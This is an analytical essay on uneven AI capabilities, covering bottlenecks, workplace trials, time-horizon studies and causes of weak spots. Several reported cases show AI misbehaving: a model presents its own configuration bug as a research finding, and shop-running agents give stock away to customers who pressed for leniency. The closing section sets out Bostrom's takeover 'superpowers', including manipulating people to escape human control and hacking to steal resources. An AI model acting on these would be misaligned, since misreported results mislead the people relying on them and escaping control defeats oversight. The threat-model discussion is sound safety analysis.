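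Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this formula to AI in 2017. They concluded that economic growth may be limited more by essential tasks that are hard to improve than by the tasks we do well. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity at tasks with 2% of the weight would raise output by only about 2%.

The row for −1 matches Amdahl's result because it describes one person doing all ten tasks in turn. The time saved on nine tasks goes to the tenth, and the job gets done nine times as fast. If ten people each do one task and can't switch, as in the last row, speeding up nine of them achieves nothing. A bottleneck is much less severe when people can move their effort to it.

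Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb build on this in *O-Ring Automation*, a 2026 working paper. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and the quality of the whole job is the product of the qualities of its tasks. A worker who does two tasks at a quality of 0.7 each gets a result of 0.49. If a machine takes over one task, also at 0.7, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other to 0.9, the result rises to 0.63, although the machine is no better than the worker was. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many people it will replace, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

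### Getting past a weakness

A workaround, often just a tool, gets past a weakness without removing it. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can use a calculator. Supporting software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests raised its score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games from middling to nearly perfect.

Repeated attempts can also make up for an unreliable step. If the weak step in the ten-step job succeeds half the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time, which raises the chance of completing the whole job from 0.46 to 0.80. But somebody has to recognize the successful attempt, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker for a research plan or a web page.

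A second model helps as a checker only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. For Mollick's website about the poet W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course, Claude Fable 5.2 set up critic agents to go over every word and fact-checkers to compare the claims with the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but none of the agents had noticed that the site was joyless, because the model couldn't recognize that problem.

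Human help is the most flexible workaround, but checking the AI's work takes time. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, while an AI draft takes one hour to check and two to fix, saving seven hours. If three drafts in ten are so poor that the person checks them and then has to start again, the average time rises to 5.4 hours, more than half the time the task takes without AI.

An organization can also redesign the job to remove the weak step. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February attempt to have agents move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. Claude's browser extension failed to copy all the text at once, and after a restart it began reading the document screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied the main text but invented the footnotes. The cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled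 article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

The article also cites METR's finding that the tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to work visually with a computer screen. At the upper end, a model that could handle five-hour software tasks might manage only three minutes of clicking. A publisher could avoid most of the clicking by writing drafts in a format that a short program could post directly, so this weakness of the agents was not an unavoidable bottleneck in publishing.

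### Do workarounds count?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses its strengths to cover a serious weakness. They object that this hides the weakness and makes the system look more general than it is. Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A user can paste an entire codebase into a large window to make up for the model's inability to store new memories. But this takes a lot of computation, and it fails on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a search engine can cover for a model's unreliable recall.

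The opposing view is that results matter more than how a system reaches them. *Levels of AGI* defines its levels this way, by what systems can do rather than by the processes inside them. Similarly, an employer only cares whether a forgetful employee turns up to meetings, even if they rely on a diary to remember them.

The opposing view is right about judging whole jobs. If a system with a notebook does the work as well as the best people, it would be odd to deny this because of the notebook. But Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the danger of extrapolating. A workaround for memory that is excellent for a two-day job may be useless for a six-month one, and an evaluator who tests only short jobs won't discover this. A fair test therefore uses a job of realistic length, allows the workarounds, and includes their cost.

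### Epoch AI tests its own replacement

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on whole tasks from its own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on the index, have roughly equal scores. But on Epoch's work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. The index evidently leaves out something that matters for this work, or gives it too little weight.

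A similar mismatch in the previous round supports this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that two earlier models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both averaged 65%. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Astra in a tie for the top of the index at that time, with Fable 5.1 behind it at 166. These two models were equal at the work but not on the index, the reverse of the later pair. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a few unusual results could shift the averages considerably, and all the tasks came from one small research group.

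The percentages are easy to misread. They give the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfied, and Epoch would hand a task over to AI only at 100%. Suppose a list had ten equally difficult items, and the model met each one independently:

| Average share of items met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real items aren't independent, but the pattern helps explain how two models can score 17 points apart and both finish nothing. It also means most of the practical benefit comes with the last few points. Hong and colleagues add that the easy items may account for much of the 65%, since the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

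In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment, but Astra presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models couldn't do.

A reviewer could have corrected this trivial mistake with one sentence. The bottleneck was that Astra didn't recognize it. The same kind of problem appeared in the November round. On research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check themselves.

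A little human help would have been enough for some tasks but not others. Hong and colleagues report that a person would have had to reject or revise every output in the October round, but rejecting an output is very different from revising it. Revising a cluttered chart is quick. In one task, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one. Repairing a whole article can take longer than writing it. In the February trial, the researcher Anson Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on an article, about forty comments in all. The model added the missing graphs and links, but so many small errors remained that he would rather have started again, which made writing the article a true bottleneck for that model.

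Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This didn't automate anyone's job, because the work moved to other tasks. Ho gives podcasts as an example. If Claude became better than people at preparing questions, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation.

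### The standard decides what counts as weak

In the November round, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an Epoch employee would. The same output could therefore satisfy one client but not another.

An MIT study covered by Fortune (2026) shows how much AI's success rate depends on the standard. It rated AI work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning usable without edits. In late 2025, models reached that level in roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of earning a 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50%, however long the task. Fortune concludes that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that require several steps, creativity or precision. The figure for usable work is a better basis for this worry than the figure for superior work, which doesn't establish it because most steps in most jobs only have to be good enough. If a job had four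 steps in a row, and AI's work on each was usable 65% of the time, all four would be usable only 18% of the time.

A claim that a system is superhuman should be judged by the higher standard, because a system whose work is only usable at every step may replace many employees without outperforming any good one.

### Starting a business and running it

In November, Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on several jobs that would normally take people weeks or months. The model turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console and, on the first try, wrote six games for it. As far as he could tell, it converted the keyboard without any public instructions. It also did original academic research, which *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as interesting and useful.

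Mollick then asked Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

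He stopped before launch because he worried that the business wouldn't give people enough for their money. Some of the systems the plan depended on didn't exist yet, and he didn't know how well Fable would handle sales and marketing. He suspects a few hours of human work a week would fill the gaps. That seems plausible, but the trial only tested planning the business, and the most likely bottleneck is running it.

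The website about Auden's course is better evidence that brief human help can be enough. After Mollick complained about the dull first version, Fable produced a childish bell-ringing game, so he had to explain again. It also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. Each correction took the model minutes. Its lack of taste did very little harm because an alert editor was there, but without one, few people would have wanted to take the course. Mollick also wonders whether he had failed to specify what he wanted, which is a fair question, since a human designer would probably have asked.

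Anthropic has tested more directly how well an AI can run a business. In Project Vend, which began in 2025 with Andon Labs, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money at first, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

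In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better records of customers and stock, and a rule that Claude had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Most of the losses stopped. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less, because it approved far more requests for leniency than it refused. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a similar shop in their office to give its stock away.

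A simple rule could fix the failure to check costs. Claude's eagerness to please was a more serious bottleneck, because the AI supervisor shared it and customers had an incentive to exploit it. The models in these shops are at least a year old, so the experiments are a better guide to what can go wrong when AI runs a business than to how well current models would do.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

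The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as video and design. A project counts as automated only if a client would accept the agent's work. Among the 2025 models in the first results, Manus did best, automating 2.5% of the projects and earning $1,720, according to Scale AI, which helped create the test. GPT-5 automated 1.7%.

A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article contrasts this with GPT-5's 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities, and concludes that readiness for work depends on a system's weakest ability. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A very low success rate on whole jobs also doesn't show whether one weakness is responsible, because a ten-step project would succeed only 1.7% of the time if every step succeeded two times in three.

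Scale AI's analysis of the failures is more useful for finding the cause. In 45.6% of the failed submissions, the work was below the standard a client would accept. In 35.7%, something was incomplete or malformed, such as a video that ended early, missing source files or an empty folder.

A person could easily spot an empty folder and send the agent back to finish, so some of these failures may have needed only a little help. It isn't clear how many, because an agent that delivers half a video may be unable to make the rest. Poor quality was probably harder to fix, since that takes a person with the skill the client wanted to buy. All the models in this first round now have successors, so the 2.5% from 2025 is a poor estimate of what agents can do today.

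### Predicting the bottleneck from a profile

Predicting a bottleneck would take fewer resources than finding it by watching a system fail. An August 2026 study, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, is a partial attempt at such prediction. It combines measurements of AI systems' abilities with employees' reports of which abilities their work needs.

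To estimate a system's abilities from its answers, the researchers have to assume how abilities combine when a question needs several of them. For each one, they take the margin *m*, the system's ability minus the level the question demands. They then combine the *k* margins with a "soft minimum":

*z* = −(1/*τ*) ln[(*e*<sup>−*τm*₁</sup> + … + *e*<sup>−*τmₖ*</sup>) / *k*].

The chance of a correct answer rises with *z*. When *τ* is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, so strong abilities make up for weak ones. As *τ* grows, the formula approaches the smallest margin, and only the weakest ability counts.

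Take a question that needs three abilities. The system exceeds the demand by 2 on two of them and falls short by 3 on the third. If a combined margin of zero means a 50% chance of success, the rules predict:

| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average (*τ* near 0) | 0.33 | 58% |
| Soft minimum (*τ* = 1) | −1.91 | 13% |
| Weakest ability only (*τ* very large) | −3 | 5% |

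The study uses *τ* = 1, which lets one serious shortfall outweigh two comfortable leads without ignoring the leads. To choose this value, the researchers generated test answers for 20 simulated systems with known abilities and checked how well their method recovered those abilities. The average correlation between true and recovered values was 0.79 with simple averaging, 0.84 at *τ* = 1 and 0.85 at *τ* = 2. They preferred *τ* = 1 because the worst-recovered ability had a higher correlation at that value.

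The simulation shows only that the method can recover what the researchers put in, because for each value of *τ* they simulated answers using the same rule they then used to analyze them. It is not evidence that real work has bottlenecks of this kind. The researchers leave the comparison with real tasks to future work, and their final suitability scores use a different rule, the geometric mean.

All six systems in the study, which came from Google and OpenAI, were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things and keeping track of objects. The 410 employees in the survey, whose jobs ranged from warehouse work to programming, put planning among the most important abilities for nearly every activity. Planning is therefore a good candidate for a bottleneck, since most work needs it and most of the systems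 lack it.

Planning was also where the strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had its largest lead, almost two levels of difficulty ahead of the next best. But the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it their work required. So a system's planning could be weak compared with its other abilities and still be good enough for a particular job. Having an expert take over the planning on a few real projects would show whether the system's planning was the bottleneck.

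## Judging whether a weakness will last

Anyone deciding how far to rely on a system held back by poor planning, or how much to fear it, also has to guess whether next year's model will plan better. Some weaknesses fade quickly, and since 2025 the best models have almost mastered the original ARC puzzles. Others last, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which remained after repeated attempts to fix it.

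### Practice with answers a program can check

The most familiar explanation for uneven abilities is reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and the training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If a program can do the scoring, the developer can run huge numbers of attempts cheaply. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a 2025 talk, Helen Toner attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and coding to this. One of her contrasting examples is business strategy, which a program can't score in this way because nobody can say today which plan will look wise in several years. Another is planning children's summer camps around dates, friends and reviews, which takes no great intellect but is also hard to score.

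In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Timothy Lee (2026) compares office work to training robots in simulation. The company Figure taught a simulated robot to walk, then transferred the result to a real one, which walked without further adjustment. The method works much less well for hammering because a hammer, unlike a floor, shifts in the hand. A small error in the simulated friction can teach the robot a grip that fails with a real hammer.

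Lee thinks programming and mathematics are like walking, in that the conditions in training closely match the real ones. Python follows the same rules in training as at work, and a proof that Lean accepts is likely to satisfy mathematicians too. Most other professions involve dealing with people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doesn't expect the massive disruption of these professions that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

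This fits the record of 2026 well, which includes both famous proofs and a joyless website. But perfect simulation doesn't guarantee success. KataGo trained on the exact rules of Go and still missed the ring attack. Models can also improve at skills that have no automatic scorer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that models once failed to explain why a joke is funny and later became good at it. How easily a program can check a skill is probably a better guide to how fast models will improve at it than to whether they ever will.

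### Examples the training data leave out

A model can also be weak at a task because its training data rarely included it. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a square tray with one empty space until they are in order.

Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols for the game, with one for each tile, one for the empty space and a full stop for "solved". Each sentence described a randomly scrambled board and then listed the moves a solving program made. He trained a small language model on a million of these sentences, so that predicting the next symbol amounted to choosing the next move.

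On 3,000 new boards, the model failed twice. It couldn't have memorized the solutions, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board that was one move from completion, making a few moves and then trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

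The cause is that random boards are almost never close to solved. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. The model therefore practiced almost entirely on hard boards.

Adding nearly solved boards to the training data is the obvious remedy. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which tested larger models from early 2025 on simple problems, likewise takes it as certain that training on those problems would fix the failures. It raises the concern that all the models' other training had not already fixed them. If every gap needs its own fix, developers have to find the gaps one by one, and users will keep finding more. Chatbots learn from far more varied material than Bhatia's model did, so their gaps should be less stark but also harder to predict.

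### Unwritten knowledge, opponents and physical objects

Other weaknesses come more from the work than from the model. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research center's finances through a university's awkward collection of websites. The colleague has to know which instructions are out of date, who can approve an exception, and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. A programmer can paste a codebase into a model's context window, but much of what this colleague knows isn't written down. A system that learned all of it might have to learn a new set of details at another university.

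METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with people who have little background knowledge of the task, such as new hires or outside contractors. A model that can complete a task that takes a newcomer eight hours may therefore be unable to complete one that takes an experienced employee eight hours. Better reasoning alone won't close this gap, because the model also needs access to the missing knowledge or a way to acquire it on the job.

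Opponents can also make a weakness last. When scientists use AI to analyze their own data, nobody is trying to mislead it. But a system that reads messages from strangers may encounter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text, and a military system faces an enemy that wants it to fail. Resistance to last year's attacks is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because attackers adapt, as they did after each repair to KataGo.

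Physical work is harder to automate partly because objects such as ropes and half-full wine glasses are difficult to simulate. Some physical tasks are easier, and Toner notes that automated laboratories can already mix certain powders and liquids and measure the results. But her husband's chemistry research involves building parts that don't quite fit, working out why, and building new ones.

Leaving physical tasks out of the definition of "superhuman overall" doesn't completely remove this weakness. Advising a colleague over video is a purely cognitive task by most definitions, but a senior chemist's advice draws on decades of handling equipment, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience doing as well.

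### Abilities that behavior doesn't reveal

Another explanation is that models lack some of the mental processes that let people recover from mistakes. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI learns from what people write and do, which reveals little of the thinking behind it. Their list of missing abilities includes metacognition, lifelong learning, and cognitive flexibility (changing strategy when the current one fails).

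Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to write an app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could write most of the program competently, but their most common failure was producing invalid positions. When the researchers gave Claude Code feedback, it kept trying the same approach instead of checking the positions with the chess library it had already loaded. The researchers expect that newer models may not make this particular mistake.

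Their statistical evidence is about long tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, a task twice as long as the horizon would succeed a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that AI results were consistent with this pattern. Mineault and colleagues use a more general formula, which amounts to

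success rate = 0.5<sup>(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>,

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the horizon. A constant risk gives *k* = 1. They estimate that *k* has been about 0.68 for leading models since GPT-4, and that it is about 0.36 for people. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Length of task | Constant risk | Models since GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 76% | 66% |
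| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 17% | 32% |

The horizon grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the shape of the models' curve hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues take this as a sign that models make fewer mistakes per step than before but are still worse than people at recovering from them.

The human column only weakly supports that conclusion. People do better on the longest tasks but worse on the short ones. A group of testers with mixed abilities could produce this pattern without anyone correcting a mistake, because weak testers would fail at short tasks while strong ones succeeded at long ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also notes that many of its human testers failed for reasons that don't apply to models.

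Mineault and colleagues also looked at 37 tests that developers had reported for three models, and found that few measured abilities such as flexibility or social reasoning. This is less surprising given that the existing classification they used labels those abilities "rarely explored" in AI. Still, developers are unlikely to fix weaknesses they don't measure. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of this data before deciding whether to collect much more. Until someone tries this, nobody will know whether these abilities need special data or will come with ordinary training.

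### Tracing failures in a small network

In a large model, nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model performs them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task with two known layers.

Each round of the task presents a board with four weights distributed among five slots. The lower layer of the task is adding up the weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which counts as low, neutral or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. If the switch is off, the next board's slot 1 total has a one-half chance of being low and a one-quarter chance each of being neutral or high. If the switch is on, the chances of low and high are swapped.

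Tsiokos trained small networks to predict the next board's category. To do this well, a network has to judge the current board and remember the effect of earlier ones, but Tsiokos did not explicitly train the networks to add up weights. Their average error became tiny, but on specially constructed sequences of boards, the worst error was about as large as if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

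Training left the networks with uneven information about the lower layer. A simple statistical model could recover the slot 1 total from a network's internal state for 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, which aren't needed for the prediction, the figure fell during training from 24–37% to 5–10%. Mistakes about slot 1 clustered at the borders between categories. In a related experiment, 433 of the 473 boards that three networks got wrong were near a border.

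Tsiokos then changed how the totals reached the prediction. The table gives the number of boards, out of 24,435, that each of three networks misread:

| Source of the totals | Misread boards |
|---|---|
| Network learns to report the totals, but its prediction can't use the report | 331, 725, 637 |
| Prediction can use the network's own report | 117, 43, 39 |
| Exact totals supplied as ordinary numbers | 317, 121, 10 |
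| Exact totals supplied with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

The networks in the top row had learned most of the totals but still made errors they could have avoided by using them. The form of the information also mattered, since the same exact totals led to many more errors when presented as ordinary numbers.

A skill can also disappear. Tsiokos started with a network that added up the weights correctly in all 1,555 test cases, then trained it only on the prediction. After a single update, the network got 393, 5 and 518 cases right in three runs. When he kept the prediction training from changing the part of the network that did the addition, it still got every case right.

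Extra training examples near the borders did not reliably fix the misreadings. The failures Bhatia describes have a simpler cause, so adding data is more likely to help. An evaluator who sees only that a model "fails at easy cases" can't tell which kind of failure it is or how hard it will be to repair. However, Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 failures on sequences that he examined closely. His networks were also very small, with about 40,000 adjustable numbers each and only three runs per condition, and he leaves open whether large models work the same way.

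### Training effort as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, propose a general theory in which training effort is a limited budget. Training consists of many small changes to a model's internal numbers, and each change helps some abilities more than others. If *W*ᵢ is the effort that goes to ability *i*, and *G*ᵢ is how much the ability improves, Shu and Wei assume that, apart from small errors,

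*αW*ᵢ ≤ *G*ᵢ ≤ *βW*ᵢ.

Here *α* is the least that a unit of effort can achieve, and *β* is the most. The paper concludes that uneven effort must lead to uneven gains, and that extra effort for one ability leaves less for the others unless the abilities overlap.

The main theorem needs the stronger assumption that a unit of effort always achieves about the same gain. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. One ability could receive one unit of effort when each unit yields a gain of 2, and another could receive two units when each yields a gain of 1. Both would gain 2 despite the uneven effort.

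Shu and Wei also assume that training never makes any of the relevant abilities worse. Tsiokos's networks, which lost an exact skill in one update, are a counterexample. Because the theory is about gains, it doesn't directly predict how uneven a model will end up. For example, a developer who spent most of the budget on a model's worst ability would make the model more even, even though the gains would be very uneven.

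The theory is most useful for its predictions, which Shu and Wei have not yet tested. If these predictions are right, making models larger while training them for the same narrow goal will leave their abilities uneven, but adding a goal for a neglected ability will revive it. On this view, many weaknesses last only as long as developers have no reason to work on them.

### Comparing progress across domains

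Causes suggest which gaps might last, but past progress shows how fast they have actually been closing. METR compared time horizons on nine existing tests and on data from Tesla's self-driving software, with results up to about March 2025:

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | About 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
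| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was far behind the leading group but improving at about the same rate, so it lagged by roughly two years. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, so the gap between it and software was widening.

These estimates are rough. Only overall scores were published for many of the tests, so METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also warns that tests tend to be cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for. The tests hardly cover management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States. The method doesn't work for some skills. For example, models did only slightly worse on long videos than on short ones, so a video's length is a poor measure of how hard it is.

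The software figures have since risen sharply. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered this much too conservative, although the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

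Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon aren't always equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolates from a recent jump should check whether it happened in a range like this, where progress is easier.

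METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were still weaker at judgment than at coding. They were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and when they designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of the tests useful.

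### Gaps that closed and gaps that stayed open

Known gaps on popular tests have often closed within a year or two. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, scores rose from a few percent to nearly perfect in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, scores rose from about 20% to nearly perfect in 15 months.

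AI models can be bad at a task even when a program could check the solution, as with jigsaw puzzles. The screenwriter John August (2026) spent several hours testing leading models on jigsaws and found in July that they were still terrible at them, although the same models could work by themselves for hours on computer security. These were one person's informal tests, so they are better evidence that a gap existed than of how large it was. The models probably did badly because developers have had little reason to train them on jigsaws.

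A model can score high on a famous test because it has gained a general ability or because its developer has fixed one narrow failure. Testing the model on a new version that the developer hasn't seen can show which happened. Inkling 2 Small did very well on the first ARC test but failed the third almost completely, so its skill at the original puzzles is probably narrow. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the third test, with suitable software, is much better evidence that a gap has closed.

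Evaluators should compare several generations of models with the same group of people. A single low score doesn't show whether a weakness is disappearing, and later models can score higher because the test has become easier, even if people's lead hasn't shrunk.

### Whether automated research would remove the weaknesses

Toner thinks AI may stay uneven for a long time, even as it improves. She contrasts this with the view that unevenness will vanish once AI can do AI research, because it will then find and fix its own weaknesses. She allows that people who hold this view might be right, but objects that they tend to skip to the end of a trend and pay too little attention to the order in which abilities arrive.

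The strongest recent evidence for fast progress is METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's findings. The estimate also relies on a general index of ability, which can rise without the weakest abilities catching up.

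How much automated research would help depends on why a weakness exists. An automated researcher could quickly add missing examples to the training data, as Bhatia's model needs, or try thousands of ways to connect two parts of a network. It would have more trouble when a model lacks feedback from the world, because more research can't make a five-year business plan produce its results in a week. But it might find ways for models to learn more from the little feedback there is, as people do. The two sides should be arguing about whether this is possible.

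Anthropic has argued that hard-to-check skills are improving too. *When AI builds itself* says that every ability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, has so far "followed the same curve". Ord disputed this in June 2026.

Anthropic offers two main pieces of evidence. The first is that Claude's success rate on Anthropic engineers' most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May. The second is a test of research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

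Both results show progress, but they can't settle the dispute. A Claude model did the judging in each case, and Anthropic accepts that the second test isn't a fair contest with people, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. The meaning of "the same curve" is also unclear. Between those two models, the time horizon for software went from about 5 hours to at least 16, while the score for judgment rose by 13 percentage points. Nobody has a way to convert one measure into the other, so these figures can't show whether judgment is keeping pace.

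METR's November results slightly favor Ord's side, since they show judgment still behind coding. But a skill can be behind and still improve at the same rate, as computer use did in 2025. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue. It also says that more data and computing power might not be able to produce the judgment of a great researcher, though it considers this unlikely. The claim about the curve covers only what Anthropic can measure, and the skills that are hardest to check are the most likely to be missing.

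### Catching up without evening out

Suppose a system has a time horizon of 100 minutes for coding and 2 minutes for some weak ability, and needs a horizon of 40 hours in each to match people at it. The growth rates below are similar to those METR found for software and self-driving.

| | Coding | Weak ability, fast growth | Weak ability, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
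| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Time to reach 40 hours | 18 months | 41 months | 17 years |

If both abilities double every four months, the weak one matches people after about three and a half years but is still 50 times behind coding, as it was at the start. People who predict that the weakness will disappear and people who predict that the system will stay uneven would both be right. If the weak ability grows slowly instead, the weakness lasts for 17 years and the gap keeps widening, although both abilities keep improving.

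An AI system can be called better than people at every task only once its slowest-improving ability passes human level. Its abilities can still be uneven above that level, even if the jaggedness index remains high. The system could be better than people on average much sooner, because its lead in coding might be large enough to outweigh the weakness. Toner's view is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all tasks, so her dispute with the optimists about automated research is largely about how long AI will be ahead at some tasks and behind at others. Even in the fast case, the system would spend almost two years ahead of people at coding and behind them at something else, and it might do a great deal with coding alone in that time.

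## Judging whether an uneven system could gain a decisive advantage

An AI system that is ahead of people at coding and behind them at something else might still be able to overpower them. A decisive strategic advantage means being able to dominate the world, so the abilities that matter are those that win contests against people trying to prevent this, not ones like taste in poetry. A system with a mediocre average across all abilities could therefore have enough of the relevant ones, while a system with a very high average could lack the one it needs.

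The decisive advantage also doesn't have to belong to the AI. A company or government could use an uneven system to dominate everyone else, with its staff handling the tasks the system does badly.

### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. He calls them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes their uses:

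| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering people's actions |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
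| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

Bostrom thinks AI systems might have very different mixes of skills, and that some narrow skills could produce others. For example, an AI that was excellent at AI research could build itself better social skills. An AI that was good at hacking could get money that way to fund research. If AI systems can gain skills in these ways, a test of a system's current abilities is a poor guide to its abilities a year later.

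But every conversion also takes some ordinary competence. An AI that steals money has to keep it, and one that hires scientists has to give them a believable reason for the work. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but has terrible judgment about people might manage one large theft and then lose its servers.

### Why a few strengths might be enough

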